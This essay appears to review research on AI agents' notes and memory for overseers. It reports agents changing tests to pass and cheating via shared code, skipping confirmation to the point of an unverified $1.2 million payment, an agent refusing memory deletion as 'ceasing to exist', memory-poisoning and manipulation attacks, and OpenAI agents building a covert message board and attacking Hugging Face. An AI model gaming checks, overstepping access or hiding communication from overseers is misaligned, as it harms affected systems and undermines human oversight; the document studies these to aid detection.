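In an invented example, an overseer wants to know whether the line "skip the login tests" in a progress file made an agent skip them. The agent skips the tests in 18 of 20 reruns with the line and in 6 of 20 without it, so the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.12. The true effect is therefore probably between 0.36 and 0.84. The line clearly makes skipping more likely, though the agent sometimes skips the tests without it.

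Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 120 reruns of each kind. Effects on rare actions are even harder to detect. If a note raises the chance of a harmful action from zero to 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns with the note will contain no cases of it.

Restoring the checkpoint can itself change what an agent does. To guard against this, *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the action that made an agent fail, re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. It also uses a placebo that reinserts the agent's original action at the same step. Someone altering notes could use a similar placebo by deleting a note and putting back identical text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that one earlier replay method reports no comparison between live and restored runs.

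*DriftGuard* (2026) applies the design directly to memories. For each suspect memory, it starts three pairs of runs from one checkpoint, keeping the original memory in one run of each pair and neutralising it in the other, then decides by majority vote. Three pairs may be enough for a warning system but are far too few to estimate an effect. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds a similar comparison into the agent's software, which tests candidate memories before choosing which to use.

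Many of the edits come from earlier work on chain of thought. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the final answers changed.

### Whether agents use their stored summaries

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made edits like these to the memories of four agent systems. They tested 13 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from factual questions to shopping on a simulated website. Some memories were raw records of every observation and action in earlier attempts, and others were lessons that a model had condensed from such records. The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or garbled the lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or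 strings of symbols.

On most tasks, altering the raw records made the agents do much worse, while altering the lessons made little difference. To test whether the agents didn't need the lessons because they could read the full records, the researchers also ran experiments on ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols barely lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. The agents seem to have benefited from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained.

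On some tasks neither kind of memory mattered. Qwen3-32B answered 100 questions from each of two sets that require several steps of reasoning. On the first set it got 62 right with its memory intact and 63 to 65 with altered memories. On the second it got 48 right with its memory intact and 43 to 47 with altered memories. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the model probably knew many of the answers already.

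Lessons could also do harm. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks where an agent succeeded without its lessons and failed with them. In most of the Qwen3-32B cases, a lesson had distracted the agent from what the user wanted.

An agent may therefore load a note and act consistently with it without using its contents. But these experiments mostly measured whether the agent completed its task, and a note can change how an agent does a task without changing whether it succeeds.

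### Notes that agents apply too widely

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured particular actions and found much larger effects. They had models do harmless tasks and write notes about them, then gave each model its notes in a new session with a different kind of task. In other sessions, the model got the raw transcript of the harmless task or no memory at all.

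In one experiment, the agent did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The later tasks were 300 simulated high-stakes situations in which the agent needed to consult the user or run a check before acting. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this step in under 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of situation. The largest effect was about 0.8 by the formula above.

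The unsafe actions came partly from how the agents wrote the notes. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", but omitted the chore that had prompted the remark. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than the user's actual instruction. But raw transcripts, which contain the user's exact words, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60%, so the agents also read too much into accurate records.

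Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so an overseer can't reliably pick out the dangerous notes by reading them.

In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing software tests that really were out of date, and kept notes on the procedure. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the program was wrong, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3% with no memory and 1% with raw transcripts. The researchers also used 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only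 from 18% to 19%.

Here notes usually had more influence than raw records, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. The content of the notes may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues judged many of their lessons too vague to guide behaviour, whereas an instruction to update a test whenever it conflicts with the program needs little interpretation. If so, a note's influence depends on how directly it bears on the agent's next decision.

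### How memories decay when agents rewrite them

Agents often revise their notes as well as adding to them, and each revision can make the notes worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI-type puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model could solve all of them every time without memory. It then wrote lessons based on the correct solutions to these same puzzles. It still solved all 19 when it drew its lessons from the whole set at once, but when it went through the set repeatedly and updated its memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

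Because 19 puzzles is a small sample, the researchers also did ten complete runs with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes of rewriting. The model solved every puzzle in at least one run without memory, but never solved 13 of them with the rewritten memory.

Rewriting can help at first. In another experiment, a coding agent had full control of its memory over 400 steps, and its accuracy rose before it fell:

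| Model | No memory | Highest accuracy | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up doing better with memory than without it. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from puzzles that had little in common, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) suggests that the damage may accumulate because the agent can't recover a lost detail once a summary has replaced the original record, and a mistake in one summary affects the next. If so, errors should grow faster than the number of rewrites.

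A model can introduce something false even when it writes a memory only once. For instance, it might learn that a user has moved to Boston and has a new job, and record that the user moved because of the job. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. They checked each memory against the passages it cited, then against more of the earlier conversation. About 60% of the memories that seemed unsupported by their citations had support elsewhere, but roughly a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported.

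Liu and Zhao then kept a later task the same and supplied the correct memory, a distorted one, or none. Either a distorted or a missing memory could make the later answers worse. An overseer who finds a false statement in an agent's notes therefore has to rule out accidental distortion before suspecting deception.

### Planted entries

Attackers can exploit an agent's trust in its own memory. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes using ordinary documentation to plant false records of success in an agent's memory, which the agent later treats as examples to follow. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack and reports that shortening or summarising the memory doesn't reliably remove the malicious instructions. In such cases, the agent may have written the note itself, but the idea came from someone else in an earlier session.

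Researchers also plant notes to study how agents influence one another. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz game in which copies of a model each hold some of the answers and can post on a shared wiki, but the rules forbid sharing answers. Copies of Gemma 3 27B posted more in large groups. To test whether the wiki pages were the cause, the researchers took pages from games with 64 copies and planted them in games with only two.

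The experiment measured how often a copy posted its answer in the second round, after reading the planted page in the first. The rate was 20% with nothing planted and 63% with the real page, close to the 67% in the 64-copy games. The page therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the difference between small and large groups.

Tan and colleagues then changed the contents of the planted notes. Each question asked for the same statistic about a different US state. The table shows the share of copies that posted, out of about 270 per condition for Gemma and 195 for Qwen3-8B.

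| Planted on the page | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 80% |
| Answers to the first question | 42% | 59% |
| The same answers, but about another state | 65% | 83% |
| The same answers as bare numbers | 13% | Not tested |
| Requests for the first answer | 10% | 87% |
| Requests for the answer the copy holds | 88% | 48% |

Copies of Gemma posted much more after reading requests for the answer they held. But they also posted more after reading answers that contained no request, even when those answers were about a state that wasn't in the current question. Tan and colleagues concluded that the copies saw from the page that posting was normal. A note's large effect therefore doesn't show that it was a request, since agents may also do what they see others have done. One model's response also doesn't predict another's, because the same requests that made Gemma post more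 made Qwen3-8B post less.

In related experiments, nearly every copy that saw a planted value for the first question gave that value as its answer. The copies had nothing to check it against, and people also tend to accept items that someone has slipped into their lists.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. They worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and their instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report that the task was impossible. When agents worked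 alone, 7% cheated.

In the team experiments, each agent could open a file of code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A label showed whether the automatic check had accepted each program. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

These figures come from teams that ran freely, so they don't isolate the entry's effect. A problem that makes cheating tempting would put more cheats in the file and also lead more agents to cheat regardless of what the file contained. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the file's contents. The main model cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in the file and 96% of the time with one accepted cheat. That is an effect of 52 percentage points, compared with an estimate of 90 from the free-running teams. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude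 Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Other experiments changed only the label. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Approval clearly encouraged the agents to cheat, but a rejected cheat still showed them a method that worked.

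Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

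Most of what these agents read was programs rather than notes. The programs were the product Vaid had asked for, and the software automatically compiled them into the shared file. In the biologists' terms, they were cues, since the agents were not instructed to write them for their teammates' benefit.

Some smaller experiments tested something closer to an agent reading a note. In one, a chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference. In another experiment, an agent wrote notes after its first problem, and a fresh agent tackled a new problem with only those notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of that difference is about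 5 points, so there may be no effect. Agents that continued to the new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Very little of the habit passed through the notes, unlike in the test-repair experiments of Liang and colleagues, where the notes often recorded an explicit procedure.

Vaid also varied the apparent author of a cheat. All 84 agents copied it when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

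### Redundant notes, unnatural edits and the writer's intention

Deleting an important note may have no effect if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. If someone deleted the line about the failed Tsit5 method from the Boltzmann solver's progress file, the agent might still find the failure in the Git history. The same problem arises when researchers resample a chain of thought by having the model redo its reasoning from a given sentence onwards. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls some sentences overdetermined because the model tends to replace them with similar ones. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times a researcher must remove an idea before it stops coming back. An experimenter can compare deleting the note alone with deleting every copy of the information, including any in code comments and version history.

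An edit can also create a situation that would never occur naturally. If a plan jumps from step 2 to step 4, the agent may stop and look for step 3, but that reaction is not evidence of what step 3 contained. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of deletion in coding agents, replaces the missing text with a one-line marker. This avoids an unexplained gap, but the agent can then react to the marker itself.

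*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal for this reason and relies mainly on resampling. For notes, that would mean returning to the point before the agent wrote the note, letting it write several versions, and comparing what happens after versions with and without the line in question. The agent might really have written any of these versions. But resampling takes longer than removal, and it won't work if the line appears in every version.

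Even a perfect test of this kind measures only the note's effect on its reader, which may differ from what the writer intended. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an agent noted during a routine clean-up that the user didn't want to confirm actions. In a later simulated session, the agent with this memory sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Nothing in the original clean-up suggests that the writer intended this. An instruction can also be meant for a teammate but have no effect because the teammate never opens the file.

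To learn about the writer, researchers could repeat Krauss's experiment with agents and vary who the agents are told will read a note. No published experiment appears to have done this. Tan and colleagues came closest when they varied what copies of Gemma were told about the other players. Some prompts described the others as instances of the same agent, and some as "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions. In games with four copies, the share of copies that posted their second-round answer was 20% with the first description and 41% with the second. When the prompt falsely gave the number of other players as 63, the increase was 5 points instead of 21.

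An agent's beliefs about other agents can therefore affect whether it writes anything for them to find. But both prompts stated that the copies couldn't contact each other, and neither named a reader for the posts. The researchers also counted how many copies posted, so the results don't show whether an agent words a note differently for itself, for a copy or for a person.

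## What agents write during long ordinary tasks

Experiments with altered notes show how a note can change what its reader does. To judge whether a note is strange, an overseer also needs to know what agents write when nobody has tampered with their notes or suspects a problem. Much of the public evidence comes from agents that play video games or run simulated businesses for days or weeks. Their notes often contain commands, words in all capitals and false statements.

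### Claude's notes on Pokémon

In *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from the 1990s, the player trains creatures, finds a way through caves and buildings, and wins eight badges. David Hershey of Anthropic runs ClaudePlaysPokemon, a public stream on which successive Claude models have tried to finish the game. A playthrough is far too long to fit in a context window. *The Blackout Strategy*, by Mills, describes how Claude regularly condenses its recent actions into a summary and stores it in a file. Claude can keep any number of files. When it first enters a Pokémon Center, where creatures heal, it might add the building's coordinates to its file on that town.

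*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes an early run that took about 35,000 actions, or perhaps 140 hours, to win three badges. People finish the whole game in about 26 hours. In *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, Claude Opus 4.5 had taken 230,000 steps and was stuck in Victory Road, near the end of the game. Opus 4.7 finally won in May 2026.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of a game. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. It mostly wrote down what other characters told it, and two of its files were near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures, one of which included the line "This information is crucial for future encounters and battles." Opus 4.6 had three badges and only 10 files, sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as "KO FAST with BITE before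 Sleep Powder lands". Anthropic chose the comparison to show that its models had improved, but the only problem in either run was poor play.

According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, earlier Claude models playing Pokémon took notes diligently but rarely read them, and viewers used to guess whether Claude would look at its notes. Opus 4.5 read them much more, and once it had written down how to do something, it could do it again. But it also depended more on the notes being right, and a single false assumption in one could hold it up for days. Later, in a mansion full of switches and barriers, it kept recording wrong conclusions about what the switches did, and needed 112,000 steps to get what it had come for.

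Agents also delete notes they still need by mistake. In the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 recorded what the switches in Victory Road looked like. The note helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. Because agents that manage their own files make this mistake, a note found missing in an investigation may not have been deleted to destroy evidence.

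### False goals in Gemini's summaries

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, which it finished in 813 hours. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a summary replaced the record of recent actions every 100 turns, and the software compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and others for things such as exploration and contingency plans.

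Some of these goals were impossible. At one point in *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to him. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA. Gemini mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for TEA, which doesn't exist in *Blue*.

Google's report uses "context poisoning" for cases where false information gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. Such errors could take a very long time to undo. Keeping several copies of the information didn't protect against errors the way it does in Hutchins's cockpit, because Gemini's goals and summaries could all repeat the same mistake.

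A second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's performance every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. But the report lists this reviewer as one cause of the fixations. It saw the same context as the agent, so it probably picked up the same errors. For the next run, Zhang told the model to play as someone completely new to the game. This helped at least partly, though it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

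### A run with public logs

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by Qingze, describes a much shorter run with a fuller record. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, and won one badge in 2,000 turns, which took just under seven hours. Qingze published every screenshot, the notes, and summaries of the model's reasoning.

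On each turn, Claude saw the current screenshot and its notes. Every 20 turns, the software replaced the conversation history with a summary that Claude wrote, but the notes stayed until Claude overwrote them. Qingze supplied an empty file with no format, and Claude made its own headings, including "TEAM", "ITEMS" and "CRITICAL". Early on, it bumped into a ledge, found a gap in it, and noted that the player can only cross ledges downwards. It had no more trouble with ledges in that run.

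In an earlier test with the same software, a small model mistakenly wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, even though it could have checked the note against a new screenshot each turn. Qingze eventually abandoned the run and later added an instruction that notes are "past guesses, not ground truth".

### Diaries in simulated businesses

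In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run typically used about 25 million tokens, but the agent's context held only the last 30,000 at any time, so the agent also had a scratchpad and two databases for storing information.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, turning $500 into $2,218. Every day it wrote a long scratchpad summary of sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad. It never read any of these summaries back, so an overseer would have been wrong to assume that every note has a future reader. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing itself may have helped the model reason, as chain of thought does. If so, the summaries were useful only while it was writing them.

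In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the same model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It also misread the rule for when the business would fail. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed imaginary executives under the heading "URGENT: Critical Business Failure Imminent", and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model went off course in some runs, and these failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up.

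*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, gives more reason to think that stored notes matter. It had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year, three times. The scratchpad was the only way to keep information once the software had cut it from the context, and scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Notes may have helped agents remember which clients had cheated them, since failing to spot such clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. But better models may also take more notes, so the correlation doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

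### Coding agents and the shortage of counts

The evidence for coding agents is thinner. Meiklejohn's *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026) describes how Claude saved a lesson after each failure on a software project and then made the same mistake again. One bug happened five times. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents ignore much of what they store, but it is one developer's account of one project.

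Few studies count what coding agents write in repositories and memory files, so there is no good estimate of how many of their notes are false, how many they never read, or how many address another agent. The accounts of agents playing Pokémon describe selected moments, the funniest and most impressive ones, and none gives the share of notes that were wrong. Hershey also changed the software between models. For example, Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in a single step than its predecessors, so its step counts aren't directly comparable with theirs.

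The AI Village, a public project in which several agents have worked alongside each other for months, would be a good place to collect such counts. Most of the runs described so far had only one main agent, so they provide little evidence about how notes change when other agents can read them.

### Agents under pressure from researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 interacting with six agents and trying to make them misbehave. Four agents, including Ash, Flux and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. All six agents had email accounts, shared Discord channels, a long-term memory file and daily logs, and could edit the files that held their own operating instructions. The paper reports eleven main case studies and several failed attacks. Because the researchers were looking for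 weaknesses, the study can't show how often they occur in normal use.

Stored text mattered most in the "constitution" case. A researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory file. The rules were on a web page that Negev could edit, and Negev later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to do particular things, such as try to get other agents to shut down. When Negev reminded Ash to read the rules, it refused about half the time, and Negev then reworded the rules until it complied. Ash sent another agent manipulative emails. It also removed people from the server after Negev added a list of banned members and asked it to enforce the bans.

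Someone who read only Ash's memory file would have seen a link, while its emails alone might have suggested that Ash wanted to shut down its rivals. The page's editing history would have pointed to Negev.

In other cases too, agents added something of their own to what people had started:

| Case | What people did | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Persuaded Ash to store a link to editable rules, then changed the rules | Ash shared the link with Jarvis |
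| Deleted names | Pressed Ash to remove researchers' names from its memory | Ash claimed that the record was gone, although its current context still held the conversation |
| Conversation histories | Asked Doug and Mira to remember every conversation | Each created a growing file without telling the owner |
| Relay | Told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other, starting with a question about coordination | They designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a skill |
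| Suspicious request | Asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file | Doug warned Mira about the researcher |

The relay shows how misleading a file can be without its history. A researcher had told the agents to talk and had chosen the subject. They talked for about an hour and stopped by themselves, but they also turned the conversation into a lasting set of instructions, which nobody had asked them to do. An investigator who found only the resulting skill, named "AGENT-COORDINATION", on an agent's computer might wrongly suspect a conspiracy.

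Doug's warning is the clearest example of coordination that agents began themselves. Their owner had only reminded them to check their email and reply. Doug and Mira posted summaries of their activities in a shared channel, where Doug saw that Mira had agreed to a request that Doug had refused. Doug warned Mira that the request was social engineering, and Mira promised to stop complying with such requests. But Shapira and colleagues found no entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have followed it in a later session. A reader would need the chat to learn of the exchange and the memory files to see that Mira's promise might not last.

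In another case, a missing note led to damage. Ash had become suspicious of a researcher who kept asking for private information, and it wasn't fooled when the researcher took the owner's display name in the same channel. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the owner's name. Ash's suspicions didn't carry over, and it obeyed the researcher's order to delete all the files that held its memory, character and tool settings.

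People prompted most of what these agents did, and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone. So when a strange instruction turns up in an agent's memory, it is worth asking early who was talking to the agent when it wrote the note and who could edit it.

### Innocent features that can alarm a reader

When an agent writes orders to an unseen reader, such as "the next session", they can sound like instructions to an accomplice. In Qingze's run, Fable 5 wrote "avoid ALL battles & grass, reach the Route 4 Pokémon Center" in its notes when its strongest creature was running out of moves. No other agent took part in the run or could read the file, so the order could only have been for Fable 5 itself a few turns later, after the software had cleared the history. With a context reset, an agent writes the same sort of order to a fresh agent because the developer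 has asked for a handover.

Urgent capitals are often just emphasis. Opus 4.6 noted that a maze wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID at ALL" of a range of positions, presumably so that it wouldn't test the wall again. Agents may also copy the style of their instructions. Qingze's prompt had a "CRITICAL RULE", and Fable 5 then gave its notes a "CRITICAL" section. In the failed vending-machine run, however, the agent that wrote in capitals had also misunderstood something. Google's report describes similar behavior as "panic". When Gemini's creatures were weak, its reasoning kept returning to needing to heal or escape, and it sometimes forgot to use its path-finding tool. An agent whose tone suddenly becomes urgent may have lost track of the facts.

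Long lists of obstacles and workarounds can look like plans to get past security. While playing *Pokémon Crystal*, Fable 5 spent 763 turns failing to cross one early route. It tried the gaps along a ledge one after another, recorded each failure and revised its plan. Those notes would read like the log of a break-in if "ledge" were replaced with "firewall". An agent has to record failed attempts or it may repeat them, so the format matters much less than whether somebody expects the agent to respect the obstacle.

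A worrying action can have an ordinary explanation. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested whether agents seek power, and an AI judge flagged some behaviour that the researchers later attributed to hallucination or lack of ability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro could see a list of upcoming tasks. After finishing its own task, it treated the list as permission to continue and used the next task's name to guess what was required. But models in the same tests also loosened login restrictions and probed for administrator access, so an overseer shouldn't assume that every such case is harmless.

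Invented facts usually come from confusion rather than deceit. Gemini wasted its own time searching for TEA and misled nobody else. Notes are more puzzling when they contain a true fact that the agent seems to have had no way of knowing. 141 turns before the game mentioned an item named "Oak's Parcel", Fable 5 wrote that it would have to collect it. The name most likely came from the model's training data, since the internet is full of guides to this game, though an overseer might suspect a leak or a message from another agent. Training data would be a much weaker explanation if the note contained a private password or the result of a test another agent ran that morning.

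Agents also write odd things about themselves. In the logs from *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Flux saw its own earlier messages on Discord, mistook them for another agent's, and decided that a second copy of itself was running, perhaps "forked from identical workspace state". It published its source code so that it could compare itself with the supposed copy, and realized its mistake after about six minutes. *On Getting Unstuck* mentions a formal letter in which Claude asked for the game to be reset. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from a list of anecdotes that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote on request, and the letter may never have existed.

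Ash made a more dramatic statement when a researcher demanded that it delete its whole memory file to earn forgiveness for naming him in public. It replied that if "forgiveness requires me to cease existing as a coherent agent", it had to decline. The researcher had been pressing Ash for one concession after another, and its software loaded files describing Ash's identity and personality on every turn, which probably encouraged it to talk this way. The reply sounds like a drive for self-preservation, but days later Ash deleted those files and its memory because someone using its owner's name told it to.

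## The message board built by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in isolation from one another, and some of them, without being asked, found ways to leave notes where other agents would see them. By July they had built a busy message board, and hundreds of the agents that used it later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

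Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on July 7 to 13. The outside investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. OpenAI's own account is nearly the only source for May and June.

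### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. It gave the agents access to Artifactory, a package store on its internal network, so they could still install software. Agents in different sandboxes all used the same Artifactory, although OpenAI never meant them to write to each other there.

On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get to the internet through Artifactory, and in the process wrote a file there. OpenAI describes this file as incidental, so it wasn't a note to anyone. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier such file, from April 20, without explaining why an agent wrote it.

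On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It guessed that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, quotes the agent's reasoning about leaving a note, which ends "but likely no". The agent clearly wrote the note for other agents, but apparently thought it was unlikely to work.

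The next day, other agents probing Artifactory began to find notes like this one, and over time they added their own. The shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to exploit a security flaw. But having write access didn't mean the messages were authorized, just as having a mailbox in Claude Code doesn't entitle an agent to pass on a forbidden request.

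OpenAI later reviewed agents' reasoning from training and found that other improvised channels had started in a similar way. One agent would write something in a shared place, often as external memory or to test a system. Another would find it, realise other agents were around, and use the same place to contact them. In the biologists' terms, the early files were cues, and agents began sending signals after noticing them. An overseer who correctly took an early file for bookkeeping could therefore have misread the next one in the same place.

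People at OpenAI noticed the board well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

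On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI switched to a rebuilt copy on July 6, which erased the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance, even though the June responders had identified it. The company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

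What the agents had learned persisted after the notes were erased. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*, reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11, while the model could still read the first board. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this model's use of improvised channels. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents running the model had started a new board.

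### The same act as a test and as a message

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the July board were among those 198.

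The agent that founded the main July board had one of the impossible tasks and called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. While looking for a way to get information out of Artifactory, it found that it could create directories there, and it made several as tests. At this stage, it reasoned that a new directory might be helpful.

Seven hours later, the founder had concluded that it couldn't solve its task, because the program discards the output of the flaw the agent had to use. It had also noticed that many other agents were using Artifactory. "Could communicate via cache names!" it reasoned, and it created a directory called "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA".

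The founder did the same thing both times, so a log of its commands without the directory names would not show that it had gone from testing a system to asking for help. The names would be more useful, since "HELP" and "SEEK_IDEA" suggest it was writing to someone else. But agents also write questions and requests in notes to themselves, and a test entry can contain any words. The founder's reasoning is much better evidence, because it identified its intended readers there before it wrote to them.

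Nearly all later messages on the board also began with "zz". Wijk and colleagues think agents followed this convention because the usual tool for reading the entries listed them in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. The founder may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked" that it saw in Artifactory. Making notes easy to find fits an intention to communicate, though it would also help an agent find its own notes later.

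The two accounts differ on when the messages began. OpenAI dates the first message in the form of a directory to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date the founder's request for help to about 23:00. The founder had learned that it could create directories seven hours before that request, so it would have made its first test directories at about 16:00, and OpenAI may have counted one of them as the first message. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues make this connection, and another agent could have written the 16:01 entry. A separate board, which the founder didn't know about, was active in a different part of Artifactory about five hours before the founder's request.

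### How the board grew

Three hours after the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. One newcomer reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and another called it a "covert mailbox among agents". The founder underestimated its own part in this, concluding that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that contained too little context for a person to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This fits the idea that copies of a model can read each other's shorthand, but similar tasks may have helped as much as similar training.

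By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had taken part, and they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran the persistent research model, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its usual safeguards.

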